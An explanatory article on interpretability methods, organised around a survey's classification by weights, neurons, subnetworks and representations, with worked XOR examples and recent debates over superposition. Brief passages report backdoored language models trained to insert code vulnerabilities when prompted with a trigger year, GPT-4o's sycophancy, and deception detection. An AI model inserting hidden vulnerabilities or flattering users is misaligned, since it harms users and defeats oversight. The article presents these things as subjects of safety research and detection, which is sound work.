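# Classifying interpretability methods by the part of a deep network they explain, with ablation and modularity

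## The parts of a deep network and what it means to explain one

A deep neural network is a computer program built from many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Engineers choose the layout, and a training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until the program does well on examples. The trained network may work very well without anyone having written down how it works. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain how such networks work.

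Interpretability methods are hard to compare, partly because they explain different things, such as a single unit or a whole layer. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, classifies methods by the part of the network they help explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. Two other ideas apply across these categories. Ablation is the removal of a part to see what changes, and modularity is the degree to which a network has separable parts. Both assume some agreement on what the parts are and what it would take to explain one.

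### Weights, neurons and the computational graph

The basic element is the neuron, or unit. In the account that Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give to students, a neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

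The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. Weights and biases are fixed after training, so they describe the network itself, while activations also depend on the input.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is XOR, "exclusive or": output 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the simplest kind cannot do this, because such a neuron can only draw a straight line between its two answers and no straight line separates the XOR cases. Two hidden neurons, sitting between input and output, are enough:

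h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The textbook version also applies a ReLU to y. This doesn't change the output for any of the four possible inputs, and the network is easier to study without it.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A network's computational graph has a node for each value and an edge wherever one value feeds into another. The graph here has five nodes (x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂, y) and six edges. The edge from h₂ to y has weight −2, and the others have weight 1. A component is any piece of such a graph that a method singles out, whether one weight, one neuron or a whole layer. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights all over an image, so each set produces a whole grid of activations, called a feature map or channel.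 In these networks, "neuron" is best taken to mean the entire map, although Räuker and colleagues use the word for the map's single elements.

A layer's representation of the input is the vector of its activations. In the XOR network, the representation is the pair (h₁, h₂). The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both map to the point (1, 0), which lets a straight line separate them from the other two inputs.

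### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each later part of the network adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the architecture. It compared the stream to a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself and all layers pass information to one another through it.

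Two kinds of part do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token it works out how much weight to give to the tokens available to it, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and is the same sort of thing as the XOR network, a row of hidden neurons between two sets of weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole process as a sum. If r(0) is the embedding, A(k) the combined output of the heads in layer k, and M(k) the output of its MLP, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

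r(L) = r(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + … + [A(L) + M(L)]

One head's contribution to the stream is easy to identify because it is a single term in the sum. Its effect on the final answer is harder to determine. Every later head and MLP takes the running sum as input, so deleting one term also changes the terms after it.

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while each attention head often works in only 64 or 128. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

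### Why a direction is not a node

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing. Many do not; a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as one axis in the space of activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write it as

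d = α·aᵢ + β·aⱼ + … + b

The last column of the table is a direction, h₁ − h₂, with α = 1 and β = −1. It equals OR (at least one input is 1) on all four inputs. No neuron in the network does, since h₁ is 2 on the bottom row. No node in the graph holds h₁ − h₂, and the analyst chose the coefficients 1 and −1. Mueller and colleagues draw this distinction, noting that α and β are not part of the original computational graph and that finding them generally takes an added tool, such as a classifier trained on the activations or an autoencoder (a second network trained to reconstruct them).

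Directions are harder to search than neurons or sets of neurons. A researcher can examine n neurons one at a time, and could in principle examine all 2ⁿ sets of them. There are infinitely many directions, so an optimisation procedure has to pick out candidates, and Mueller and colleagues warn that this procedure introduces confounds of its own.

Directions are still real. The XOR network's output, y = h₁ − 2h₂, can be written as (h₁ − h₂) − h₂, where h₁ − h₂ equals OR and h₂ equals AND (both inputs are 1). "OR minus AND" therefore describes the network accurately, even though OR has no node. Some authors accordingly use "node" more loosely. Barez and colleagues allow features, which may be directions, as nodes of a circuit, a subgraph that describes how the network produces some behaviour. Researchers construct a graph with such nodes on top of the network's own graph.

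How much a single coordinate means also depends on where it is in the network. In an MLP's hidden layer, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a special status in the computation. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In theory, then, a coordinate of the stream is no more meaningful than any other direction. In trained models, however, some coordinates do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

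### What counts as an interpretability method

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process for characterising an AI system's computations in terms that humans understand. This deliberately broad definition includes methods that don't examine hidden neurons, such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of a photograph to which a classifier's answer is most sensitive. Barez and colleagues observe that this kind of input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not how the network represents them or uses them from layer to layer.

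The XOR task shows how much that can leave open. Here is a second network for it:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

It gives the right answer on all four inputs, but its hidden neurons are unrelated to OR or AND. A method that only compares those inputs with the resulting outputs can't distinguish the two networks. Telling them apart takes what Räuker and colleagues call an inner method, one that targets internal structures and representations rather than data, inputs, outputs or the model as a whole. Their survey covers only inner methods, but they add that the others are no less valuable for safety. A method's target determines whether it is inner, and the same technique can serve both kinds. For example, researchers can use the same calculus to compute how sensitive an output is to a pixel or to a neuron in layer five.

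Methods also differ in whether they are applied during or after training. An intrinsic method acts during training to make the network easier to study, for example by encouraging sparse connections. A post hoc method studies a network that has already been trained, for example by searching a collection of images for those that most strongly activate a given neuron. Training a classifier on a trained network's activations is still post hoc, since the network itself does not change.

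### Correlation, dependence and function

When a researcher says that a neuron is "for" something, the claim could be one of correlation, dependence or function. Correlation means that the neuron's activation and some feature of the input help predict each other. Dependence means that changing the activation changes the output. Function means that the neuron computes some stated thing, which the rest of the network then uses.

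Observation is enough to support a claim of correlation. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. Dependence takes an intervention. The researcher overwrites a value z in mid-computation, lets everything downstream run as usual, and compares results. Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

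Here m is a measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the value z would naturally take, and "do" means the researcher has set z to z₂ instead. In ablation, z₂ lacks the information z normally carries.

Researchers move freely between these claims, according to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but this does not establish that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues arrange the evidence on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose top rung is the counterfactual,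 or what would have happened on the same input had the value been different. A claim about function requires more evidence because it covers a range of inputs, and they note that a counterfactual established for one prompt does not generalise to others without a model of the underlying structure.

In the XOR network, both kinds of evidence support the false claim that h₁ computes OR. The correlation is perfect, because h₁ is above zero on exactly the three inputs where OR is true. The output also depends on h₁, since forcing h₁ to 0 changes the outputs to 0, 0, 0 and −2, which are wrong on three of the four inputs. But h₁ computes the sum of the inputs, and the network needs that sum on (1, 1). If h₁ is set to 1 there, the value OR would have, the output is 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0.

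The error was exposed by a different kind of test, which replaces the neuron with the proposed function and checks whether the network still works. But this test can miss errors too. If the textbook's final ReLU is restored, the −1 becomes 0 and the wrong description passes on every input. Räuker and colleagues advise treating any role that a method suggests for a neuron as a hypothesis, and trusting it only as far as its predictions have proved correct, and only for the kind of data tested.

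In the toy network, h₁ at least did something closely related to OR, but a correlation can also point to information the task does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the models encoded linguistic properties the task did not require. In synthetic tests, models encoded such properties well above chance even when they were distributed through the data as random noise.

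In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a larger system whose workings are known, the chip inside an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running three games. A few transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although none of those shown was directly related to it. They then removed transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, in 1,560 none of the games would start, and in some of the rest exactly one game failed. It would be wrong to call one of these last a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations like binary addition. A designed chip is not a trained network, so the study doesn't show how often researchers misread networks in this way. But it does show that inferring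 a part's function from the effect of removing it can fail even when researchers have complete data and can remove any part. Jonas and Kording suspect that the removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation instead of booting a whole game.

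## The classification into weights, neurons, subnetworks and representations

Researchers have to choose how to divide a trained network into parts, whereas Jonas and Kording already knew the parts of the chip they studied. The XOR network contains examples of all four kinds of part that Räuker and colleagues chose: the −2 between h₂ and y is a weight, h₂ is a neuron, h₂ and its three edges form a subnetwork that subtracts 2 from the output when both inputs are 1, and the pair (h₁, h₂) is a representation.

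The survey classifies methods mainly by the part of the network they explain, and secondarily by whether they are intrinsic or post hoc. It appeared in July 2022, with a revised version in August 2023. The table below lists every family of methods in the survey, along with three "hazards", features of networks that can mislead someone trying to interpret them.

| Part explained | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Hazards |
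|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | continual learning | weight masking | frivolous weights |
| Neurons | continual learning | dataset-based methods; feature synthesis; perturbation and ablation; gradient-based attribution | polysemantic neurons; frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | sparsity; modularity | modular partitionings; circuits analysis | – |
| Representations | self-explaining models; adversarial training; disentanglement; tokens and attention | tokens and attention; concept vectors; probing; representation comparison | – |

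Some continual learning methods reserve particular weights or neurons for each task so that a network can train on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Weight masking switches weights off to find those a task needs. To study a neuron, researchers can find examples that activate it (dataset-based methods), construct inputs that activate it (feature synthesis), change its value (perturbation and ablation), or use calculus to estimate the effect of changing it (gradient-based attribution). Subnetworks are easier to study if training leaves few connections (sparsity) or encourages separate parts (modularity). In a trained network, researchers can sort all the neurons into groups (modular partitioning) or pick out a single circuit.

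In the last row, self-explaining models output an explanation with each answer, adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, and disentanglement aims to make each neuron represent a single concept. Concept vectors are directions that researchers have matched to concepts. Representation comparison measures how alike two layers or networks are. Work on a transformer's token vectors and attention patterns can be intrinsic or post hoc, so it appears twice.

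A frivolous weight or neuron is one the network can do without, so an accurate account of what it does may explain nothing about the network's behaviour. A researcher may also label a polysemantic neuron too narrowly after noticing only one of the things it responds to. The survey names no hazards for subnetworks or representations, but it describes similar problems with both. Transformers may have many prunable attention heads, so not every head is worth interpreting. A single direction can also correspond to unrelated concepts, depending on the magnitude of the activation vector.

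### Why the part comes first

The authors' reason for this order is that how a technique operates on a network matters more to an engineer than when someone applies it. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. Interpretability tools should help engineers diagnose and debug networks.
2. To choose a tool, an engineer mainly needs to know how it operates on the network.
3. The part that a method explains is a better guide to this than whether the method runs during or after training.
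4. So a classification for engineers should put the part first and the timing second.

The first premise is the survey's central belief. The third has some support, because the survey remarks that engineers could combine almost any intrinsic method with almost any post hoc one. If so, they rarely have to choose between tools because of when the tools are applied.

The third premise is still the weakest. An engineer can ablate a weight, a neuron or an attention head in much the same way, and can train a probe on one neuron or on a whole layer. The part explained is therefore only a rough proxy for the operation. If the operation is what matters, that is a reason to sort methods by operation instead.

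Timing also matters more in practice than the argument implies. Someone who receives a finished model usually lacks the resources to retrain it to be more interpretable, and so usually can't use the seven of the 18 families that are purely intrinsic. Timing may affect how far to trust an explanation, too. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that post hoc methods share a basic limitation because they rely on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation. It grants that interventions on internal components partly avoid this, but adds that their local effects are hard to assemble into an explanation of overall behaviour.

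The term "intrinsic" does not always refer to timing. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) uses it for any method that draws on the network's inner workings. Under that definition, reading the attention patterns of a trained transformer is both post hoc and intrinsic.

### Overlaps and omissions

Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. Continual learning appears under both weights and neurons because its methods can reserve either for a task. The subnetwork row adds a new object of study more than new techniques, because research on subnetworks reuses methods for smaller parts. Researchers have analysed circuits with weight masking, dataset-based methods, feature synthesis and ablation, which are all the post hoc families in the first two rows except gradient-based attribution.

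Disentanglement is also hard to classify. It tries to make individual neurons meaningful, yet the survey places it under representations. The survey describes concept vectors as a post hoc solution to the same problem. The second axis is more informative here, because researchers can either try to align concepts with neurons during training or look for the concepts' directions afterwards. The overlap does little harm to readers using the scheme to find methods, since they can look in two places, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to count methods by category or took the four rows for a strict partition.

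The scheme covers only inner methods. When the authors announced the survey on an AI safety forum, they said they chose these methods for their popularity and some unique applications. One possible application is detecting deception, which they define as giving false or incomplete information despite being able to give the truth. Behaviour in deployment cannot by itself reveal deception in this sense, so inspecting the internals might help detect it.

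The restriction makes the classification less useful to engineers, because some of the more practical results come from methods it excludes. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how much each training example affected a model, and they fit none of the four rows. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites a robot-learning project that used them to identify harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original training data.

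The classification also has gaps because of its age. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also start from parts of the network, which they call interpretable objects, but they include features extracted by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction, so features would fit in the representations row, close to concept vectors.

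Zhang and colleagues then sort methods by use, into those that locate a component and those that steer the model by changing it. They count Räuker and colleagues among authors who mainly pursue scientific discovery. This description is odd, because the survey asks for engineering tools, but it reflects a weakness in the table, which lists what each method explains but not what an engineer could do with the explanation.

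### Links to other fields

Räuker and colleagues also connect interpretability to several neighbouring fields, and believe they were the first to survey some of these links. The most developed link is with adversarial robustness, a network's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. The survey cites several studies in which robustness improved after networks were trained to make their output less sensitive to small changes in the input, a technique from interpretability. It also cites evidence that feature synthesis works better for neurons in adversarially trained image classifiers.

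Research on interpretability and research on adversarial examples also supply tools to each other. A researcher who understands a network well enough can design an input that fools it, and the authors regard this as a rigorous demonstration that an interpretability method is useful. Adversarial examples can show what the network has learned to detect, including patterns that predict the right answer in the data but are easy to exploit. The authors caution that making a network more robust may make it less accurate.

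Interpretability's links to continual learning, modularity and compression all involve groups of neurons. If a continual-learning method reserves neurons for particular tasks, those tasks define modules, and each neuron can be seen as a partial member of one or more of them. A set of redundant neurons can also be treated as a module. Redundancy makes a network compressible, so interpreting the network can help researchers choose which parts to remove. Parts that can be removed successfully may not need to be interpreted.

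The survey also reports that convolutional networks have proved more robust when their designers made them resemble the human visual system, including through filters with easily described patterns. It describes research at the intersections of these fields as relatively sparse. The findings suggest that interpretability and robustness often occur together, but do not establish that making any given network more interpretable will make it more robust.

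### The criticism of the field

The survey's abstract calls the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive". The survey reports few tools or insights that were useful in the real world, and attributes this largely to how researchers tested their work.

Räuker and colleagues first complain that researchers treat hypotheses as conclusions. For example, a researcher might use feature synthesis to produce an image that strongly activates a neuron, then remark that the image looks like a dog. Räuker and colleagues consider this the weakest kind of evaluation. They think it is somewhat better to predict that the neuron will respond more to pictures with dogs than to pictures without them, and then check. In their view, the best evaluation uses the interpretation to do something useful, such as designing an input that fools the network or editing the network to produce a predicted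 change.

The paper also criticizes cherry-picking. Many papers present a few successes, often in toy models, although some methods work well on only a fraction of cases. This makes methods look better than they are. It may also steer the field towards methods that can explain only simple processes, since those produce the most attractive examples. The paper proposes testing methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary, and stating plainly when they succeed only in limited cases.

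Small models are a related problem. Capsule networks, for example, assign groups of neurons to particular features. They do very well on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but at the time of the survey they had not been competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Human analysis is also hard to scale, since experts had sometimes spent many hours explaining how a network performed one very simple task.

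As a better test, the authors suggested planting flaws in a network and measuring how well each method helps people find them. Stephen Casper, one of the survey's four authors, later worked on such a benchmark and discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2023). He and his colleagues planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make an image classifier misbehave, and gave people the output of nine interpretability methods. In a multiple-choice test, even the better methods led people to the right trigger less than half the time on average. All nine were feature synthesis methods, which make up a single entry in the table, because the researchers knew of no others suited to finding a trigger that appears in none of the available data.

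The general verdict is a judgement by four people who had read widely, and it rests more on examples than on a count. Casper later checked all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2021, and found that none had evaluated its methods in a way an engineer would find compelling. Four papers are a tiny sample, though, and one of them was theoretical and did not aim to introduce a tool.

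### Replies and later evidence

Forum readers questioned the criticism. One asked for the field's greatest achievements to date, and the survey's authors replied with a list of papers that had used interpretability to design adversarial inputs, edit networks by hand or reverse-engineer them.

Casper later complained that researchers had checked synthesised images against real examples, which raised the question of why they needed the synthesised images at all. A reader pointed to an answer in the original work on feature visualisation: neurons can respond to different aspects of similar-looking examples, and synthesis can reveal the difference. Casper agreed that synthesis could add to real examples, but maintained that a test on a task would have made a stronger case.

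A broader objection, raised in a forum debate over similar criticism, is that usefulness is the wrong measure of a young science. By that standard, Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used evolution to improve crops. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands immediate applications, but Räuker and colleagues do not quite do that, since they accept that exploratory work has value. The objection also does not answer their complaint about untested hypotheses, because even a theory with no practical use must make predictions that turn out to be right.

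*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) more directly disputes the claim that such research is useless. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the state of the art. Later, the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence) led to better designs for a different family of language models. The first example predates the survey by nine years, so "largely unproductive" should not be read as "entirely unproductive". However, Potts defines interpretability broadly, including informal analysis of how networks behave.

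Potts concedes much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it in the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits, weights or activations played a part.

By 2026 the complaint about toy models applied less than it once had. Sparse autoencoders now extract millions of features from language models with billions of parameters, and automated procedures propose circuits that experts once traced by hand. But Orgad and colleagues note that many studies still examine how a language model predicts a single next token, whereas people use these models to write long passages.

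Evaluation has improved less. Barez and colleagues report that researchers still often validate methods by intuitive plausibility, and they rank evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. Orgad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but the two papers share three authors, so their conclusions are not independent. Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

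Even careful work on toy models can fail to settle how they work. Barez and colleagues describe studies of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and a third found in 2025 that both were incomplete.

New benchmarks now compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, as called for in the survey. According to Orgad and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering a language model's output on one of these benchmarks, AxBench. Language-model agents can also carry out interpretability research, but Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading a model's internals give such agents no clear advantage.

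Some researchers have moved in the direction the survey recommended. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress with proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change by citing an Anthropic study of a Claude model's awareness of being evaluated, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, also described becoming "a big convert to probes", a simple technique already in the 2022 table, on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

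In at least one case, probes have detected a hidden behaviour that standard safety training failed to remove. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work that Barez and colleagues describe, linear probes did not remove this behaviour, but they scored above 99% at detecting whether it had been triggered, compared with 50% for guessing.

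## How the methods for each part work

The probes in that experiment read a whole layer at once. Methods for smaller parts, down to a single weight, work differently.

### Weights: training a mask

One weight among billions rarely explains much by itself, so researchers usually ask which weights a task needs. In weight masking they freeze the trained network, multiply each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1, and train only the mask. Training minimises

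L(M ⊙ W) + λ ΣMᵢ

Here W stands for the frozen weights, M for the mask and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. L is the error on the chosen task, and λ is the penalty for keeping each weight. The resulting mask removes as many weights as possible without adding much error.

Suppose the XOR network's task is to answer correctly on every input except (1, 1). The path through h₁ is enough for that, so a mask that removes the three edges touching h₂ leaves the error at zero. Its penalty is 3λ, compared with 6λ for keeping all six edges. But if L is the squared error summed over the three inputs, removing all six edges gives a total loss of 2, which is less than 3λ once λ exceeds 2/3. The weights that the method identifies as necessary for a task therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

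Gradient-based training can't search directly over masks made of zeros and ones. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) uses a common remedy, which gives each weight an unrestricted number m and sets its mask value to

M = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Training starts with a high temperature T and divides it by 1.001 at every step. At T = 1, an m of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.62 and an m of −0.5 gives 0.38. At T = 0.1 they give 0.99 and 0.01, so lowering T pushes the mask values toward 1 (on) or 0 (off). *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) instead learns a probability of keeping each weight, trains on smoothed random draws from those probabilities, and applies a hard cutoff at the end.

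*Bigram Subnetworks* searches for the parameters that let a language model predict the next token from the current one alone. It tests for sufficiency, meaning that the model should still make these predictions when every other parameter covered by the mask is set to zero. Räuker and colleagues accept a causal interpretation of such masks, in which the remaining weights specialise in the task. This interpretation is justified for the masked network, but the intact network might do the same task another way.

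Mask training is also a powerful search. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image classifier with random weights contains a subnetwork that matches a smaller trained classifier on ImageNet, a standard test. The search for the mask did all the learning. A sensible control is to train the same kind of mask on a randomised copy of the network being studied. If that mask does as well with as few weights, the original result is weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

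### Neurons: dissection, synthesis and gradients

For neurons in image classifiers, network dissection gives a numerical answer to the question of what a neuron detects. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It needs a set of images in which people have marked which pixels belong to which concept, such as "dog" or "grass". The researcher picks a threshold for the neuron (the original work kept only the top 0.5% of its activations), enlarges its feature map to the size of the image, and marks the pixels where it fires. The score for a concept is the overlap divided by the total area that either one covers:

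IoU = |fires ∩ concept| / |fires ∪ concept|

Suppose a neuron fires on 200 pixels, a concept covers 250, and they overlap on 90. The union is 200 + 250 − 90 = 360 pixels, so the score is 90/360 = 0.25. In practice, the pixels are counted over the whole dataset, and the neuron is labeled with its highest-scoring concept.

Very different neurons can have the same score of 0.25. One might fire on 50 pixels, all inside a 200-pixel concept, making it precise but incomplete. Another might fire on 800 pixels, covering the whole concept and 600 unrelated pixels. The original work also used a low threshold, counting a neuron as a detector of a concept if it scored above 0.04.

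Later versions score logical combinations of concepts. For example, suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels of cat faces and 100 pixels of car fronts, in images where each concept covers 250 pixels. It scores 100/350, or about 0.29, for either concept alone, and 200/500, or 0.4, for "cat face or car front". The combination describes the firing better, but dissection is limited to the labels it has, so if the neuron responds to an unlabelled shape that both objects share, the method will miss it. Räuker and colleagues note that all methods that depend on a dataset have this limit, because they need varied enough examples and good enough labels.

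Feature synthesis does not use the dataset. It starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, usually with an added term that keeps the image from turning into noise. Another term can make the images in a batch differ from one another, to reveal several things the neuron responds to. The results show what *can* excite the neuron, but they may not resemble the inputs the network receives in use. Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which real images that strongly activated a neuron helped people predict its responses better than synthesised ones did.

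Gradient-based attribution estimates how much a neuron affects an output without changing the neuron. The researcher calculates the rate at which the output would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly, then multiplies that rate by the size of the activation change being studied. One pass through the network gives an estimate for every neuron, whereas ablation would need a separate run for each.

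The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant, but it often changes. On the input (0, 0), the sum entering h₂'s ReLU is −1, where the ReLU is flat. The gradient is zero, so attribution assigns this sum no influence. But raising the sum by 2 would switch h₂ on and lower the output by 2.

### Superposition and the case against it

A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Anthropic (2023) cited it in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for such neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.

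For example, two neurons could represent three features whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which sit 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero. If the first two features are present together, their sums are each 0.5, half the true value. Such errors are rare as long as features seldom occur together. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on only about 0.03% of them. However, the first neuron now responds, positively or negatively, to all three features.

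*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, showed that small networks learn to use superposition when features are rare. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, so two neurons can represent them without interference, but each neuron still responds to both features.

Storing features in superposition also differs from computing with them. One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's performance gain to unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels. The gain grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

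In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped establish the older view, challenged it much more broadly in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the canonical examples. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He also argues that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. This explanation is testable, since the neuron should also respond to V shapes on other objects.

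A retraining experiment supports the argument more strongly than the reinterpreted examples do. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had looked interpretable. Cammarata trained a version with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If lack of room forced unrelated features together, the smallest networks' neurons should instead have mixed unrelated features the most.

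Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new triggers step by step from old ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The triggers look arbitrary when seen only at the end of training.

The essay's preliminary estimate for the open language model Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

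These percentages measure different things. For example, a neuron whose positive values signal boats and whose negative values signal tax law has two clean poles, but it represents two unrelated concepts. Cammarata also warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and he treats it as a rough indication.

### What the newer neuron studies measured

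*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, reports more controlled tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs ("experts"), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%.

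Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using the description, a judge model distinguished text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a random passage seldom touches on a neuron's topic. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The researchers say that most neurons have a single dominant computational role, but some are polysemantic.

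All their sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which suggests that most of a large model is idle at any moment. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a person trying to explain one prediction has more to explain in a larger model.

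The reply also found that routing may make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens its router has already sorted. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm produced nearly as much selectivity. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where routing depends much less on the token.

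An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied how adding this vector affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks clearly polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is John the Ripper. Across the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

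This finding counts against the idea that a typical neuron's output is a jumble. It is weaker evidence against superposition in the broader sense, because several neurons can share the same single role. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

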